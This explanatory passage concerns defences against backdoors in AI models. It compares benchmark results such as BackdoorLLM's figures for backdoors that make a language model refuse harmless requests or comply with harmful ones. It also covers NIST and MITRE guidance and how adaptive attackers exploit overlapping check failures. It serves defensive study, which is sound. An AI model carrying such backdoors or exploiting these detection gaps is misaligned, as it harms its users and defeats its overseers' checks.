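They also criticise many existing checks on inputs and outputs as too slow for a live service, because these checks need repeated queries or a long search. That is a fair objection to running the checks on every request, but they could still be used as a second check on flagged requests.

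### Organising a benchmark

Benchmark software has to know when to run each defence and which files to load. BackdoorMBTI's *Defenses* page, part of the documentation for a toolkit that covers images, text and audio, gives the stage, inputs and outputs of nine defences. The stage is not very informative, because seven of the nine are "post-training", including both STRIP and activation clustering. Grouping the defences by their inputs is more useful:

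| What the user supplies | Defence | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect model | MNTD, FreeEagle | A detection result |
| Suspect model | CLP | A clean model |
| Suspect model and clean data | STRIP | A clean dataset |
| Suspect model and clean data | Fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning | A clean model |
| Suspect model and clean data | Neural Cleanse | A clean model and the trigger pattern |
| Suspect model and poisoned data | Anti-Backdoor Learning | A clean model |
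| Suspect model, clean data and poisoned data | Activation clustering | A clean model and a clean dataset |

Someone who has downloaded a model without any data can see that they can use only the first three defences. However, these entries describe the toolkit's software, which can differ from the original method. Chen and colleagues designed activation clustering to work without trusted clean data, but the toolkit asks for some. The toolkit's version of STRIP returns a cleaned dataset, whereas the original flags suspicious inputs as they reach a running model. MNTD appears to need only the suspect model, but someone first has to train many clean and backdoored models for comparison.

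*BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024), which Reese and colleagues call one of the first benchmarks for backdoors in large language models, sorts defences into only two groups. Training-time defences find or remove poisoned examples, and post-training defences remove or suppress a backdoor in a finished model. There is no separate group for checks on live requests, although one of the seven defences tested, LLM-Judge, tries to recognise prompts that contain a trigger, which it struggled to do.

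They judged the other six by the attack success rate (ASR) that remained. These are the averages over five kinds of poisoning in LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, a 2023 model. One backdoor made the model refuse harmless requests, and the other made it comply with harmful ones:

| Defence | ASR, refusing harmless requests | ASR, complying with harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 84% |
| Compression | 82% | 83% |
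| Fine-tuning | 38% | 84% |
| Pruning | 27% | 86% |
| Changes to decoding | 18% | 84% |
| CRoW | 5% | 86% |
| CleanGen | 0.1% | 42% |

The 84% at the top of the last column comes from the benchmark's main results. Its table of defences gives 96%, but the five figures behind that average are identical to those for a different task, sentiment misclassification, so they are probably a copying error. Against the corrected baseline, only CleanGen made much difference to the second backdoor. The corrected baseline also fits the remark by Li, Huang and colleagues that some defences raised the ASR.

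The label "post-training" is a poor guide to how well a defence will work, and it omits some of what a defence needs. According to Park and colleagues, CleanGen compares the suspect model with a clean reference model, which many defenders do not have.

Li, Huang and colleagues tested these defences only against poisoned data. They found no public code for defences against other types of attack, such as edited weights and malicious reasoning in the prompt. A missing result in a benchmark may therefore reflect a lack of available code, and does not show that defence is impossible.

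### NIST and MITRE

Two widely used guides to attacks on AI systems also list defences. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) is a taxonomy from NIST, the US standards institute that ran the TrojAI tests. *ATLAS* (2020) is a public catalogue maintained by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, and its latest release was in July 2026.

NIST sorts its material mainly by attack, so a reader looks up a threat and finds the mitigations listed under it. For backdoor poisoning, it describes four classes: training data sanitisation, trigger reconstruction, model inspection and sanitisation, and certified defences. MITRE lists mitigations separately and labels each with the phases of a system's life in which it applies. Their entries correspond roughly to the objects in the grid of stage against object:

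| What the check judges | NIST | MITRE |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Training data sanitisation | Sanitize Training Data |
| The finished model | Trigger reconstruction; model inspection and sanitisation | Validate AI Model |
| Live inputs and outputs | Detecting triggers at inference, under generative AI | Predictive AI Adversarial Input Detection; Generative AI Guardrails |
| Whether a file has changed | Cryptographic hashes for downloaded training data | Verify AI Artifacts |

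None of NIST's four classes covers checks on live inputs. NIST mentions detecting triggers at inference only in its chapter on generative AI, so someone who reads only the section on backdoors in classifiers could overlook checks like STRIP. Its two classes for finished models both cover ways to check whether a model has a backdoor, but they differ in technique. Certified defences belong with robust training. Some divide the training data into parts and train a model on each, so that a few poisoned examples can influence only some of the models.

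NIST also lists limitations that are not apparent from the class names. In one study it cites, Spectral Signatures and activation clustering were ineffective against clean-label backdoors in malware classifiers. Most of the mitigations were designed for image classifiers and fixed triggers, so an organisation that uses one from every class may still be unprotected against a trigger that depends on the input's meaning.

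Poison forensics, a method NIST describes, belongs in a previously empty cell of the grid, for judging training data while the model is in use. After a defender discovers an attack on a running system, the method traces it back to the training examples responsible, so the defender must have kept the training data. It can't prevent the first attack, but it could help the defender remove the poison before retraining.

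MITRE assigns most mitigations to several phases, whereas the grid gives each check a single stage. MITRE places data sanitisation in both data preparation and monitoring and maintenance, because a system that keeps learning keeps taking in new data. If an owner retrains a model every month, both descriptions are correct, because the training-time check has to run again each time.

MITRE's "Validate AI Model" entry recommends testing for backdoor triggers but doesn't prescribe a method, so the reader still has to choose a scanner. Its entry on input detection covers adversarial examples, and a filter built for those might miss a backdoor trigger such as a small yellow square on a stop sign. Guardrails, which filter prompts and answers for unwanted content, are not designed specifically for triggers either.

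"Verify AI Artifacts" recommends comparing cryptographic checksums to check that nobody has modified a file. The comparison can reveal tampering during a download, but if the attacker published the model, the backdoored file will match its checksum. MITRE lists this check for phases up to model engineering, so the listing doesn't cover later changes to weights in memory.

MITRE labels the publication of poisoned models "Realized", while some other techniques are only "Demonstrated" or "Feasible". The entry covers both manipulated weights and ordinary malicious code in model files, so the label is not evidence that real attackers have used hidden triggers.

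### Choosing checks by access

Defenders can start from what they can inspect. For example, a hospital that trains a small classifier on its own X-rays has the data, the training run and the finished model, so it can use checks from every stage. Activation clustering is practical because a second training run takes little compute. The hospital can then scan the finished model and use a distance score on new X-rays. It should also keep the training data in case it later needs to trace an attack. Its main weak point is the software it did not write, such as its training libraries.

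A software company that fine-tunes a downloaded language model to write code has the weights and its own new data, but not the original training data. It could proceed in this order:

1. Compare the download with the publisher's checksum, and scan the files for ordinary malware.
2. Scan the model for backdoors before spending money on fine-tuning.
3. Screen the fine-tuning data.
4. Scan the model again after fine-tuning, and once more after any compression.
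5. Monitor activations and check the generated code while the model is in use.

The second step is worthwhile because, as NIST notes, backdoors can survive fine-tuning and further safety training. The fourth is necessary because some backdoors are dormant until the model changes. Comparing the scans also helps locate the source of a backdoor. If only the scan after fine-tuning raises an alarm, the company's own data is the likely source, though a dormant backdoor in the downloaded model would produce the same result.

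A company that only calls a model through an API has the fewest options. It can't inspect the training data or the weights, and NIST notes that services differ in whether they return token probabilities. If the service returns them, the company may be able to use ConfGuard. STAR also needs the probability of the same text without the prompt, which is unavailable if the service only gives probabilities for text it has just generated. Output-to-input loops need only text, but their result applies only to the version tested, and the provider may replace the model.

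Some measures that protect a model's provider make it harder for customers to detect backdoors. To prevent model theft and other attacks, MITRE recommends limiting the number of queries and, for predictive models such as classifiers, withholding confidence scores or making them less precise. STRIP needs those scores, and with 100 blends per image, a customer using it on a rented image classifier would have to send 101 queries to check and classify one picture.

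An API customer may therefore get more protection from limiting what the model's output can do. NIST recommends treating models as untrusted components and designing applications so that harmful outputs cause less damage. For example, the customer could scan generated code for vulnerabilities and run it without access to important files. These measures can limit the harm from a backdoor even if the customer never detects it.

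### Combining three checks

Suppose the hospital uses one check on its training data, one on the finished model and one on live X-rays, and that each misses 20% of attacks. If the misses are independent, the share of attacks that gets past all three is

$$0.2 \times 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.008,$$

or 0.8%. But if all three checks miss the same attacks, 20% get through, and the second and third checks add nothing.

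Even a partial overlap removes most of the benefit. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 attacks use a change in image style that none of the checks can detect, and that each check independently misses one in nine of the other 900. Each check still misses 200 attacks, or 20%. All three miss the 100 style attacks and about one other, so roughly 10% get through. That is over twelve times the 0.8% that would get through if all the misses were independent.

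An adaptive attacker would look for this kind of overlap. The limit of 20% also assumes that each check's miss rate stays the same when the attacker knows about the check. SPECTRE's miss rate, for instance, rose to over 90% in two adaptive attacks. If all three of the hospital's checks failed as badly, nearly every attack would succeed.

The calculation also assumes that every attack leaves something for each check to find. If tampered library code inserts the backdoor, the stored images are clean and only the last two checks can detect it, so 4% of attacks get through even if the checks miss independently. If the attacker changes the weights of the running model, only the live check can detect the change, and 20% get through.

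The false alarm rates of the three checks cannot be added together, because one check rejects training images, another models and the third requests. Suppose each has a false positive rate of 1%, and the hospital has 100,000 clean training images, one clean model and a million harmless requests a year. It should expect to flag 1,000 of the images and 10,000 of the requests, and it has a 1% chance of rejecting the model.

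The hospital could instead compare them by the staff time they take. Reviewing the images at a minute each would take about 17 hours, and reviewing the requests at the same rate would take about 167 hours. If investigating a rejected model takes 80 hours, a 1% chance of rejection adds 0.8 hours on average. The live check therefore accounts for over 90% of the expected staff time.
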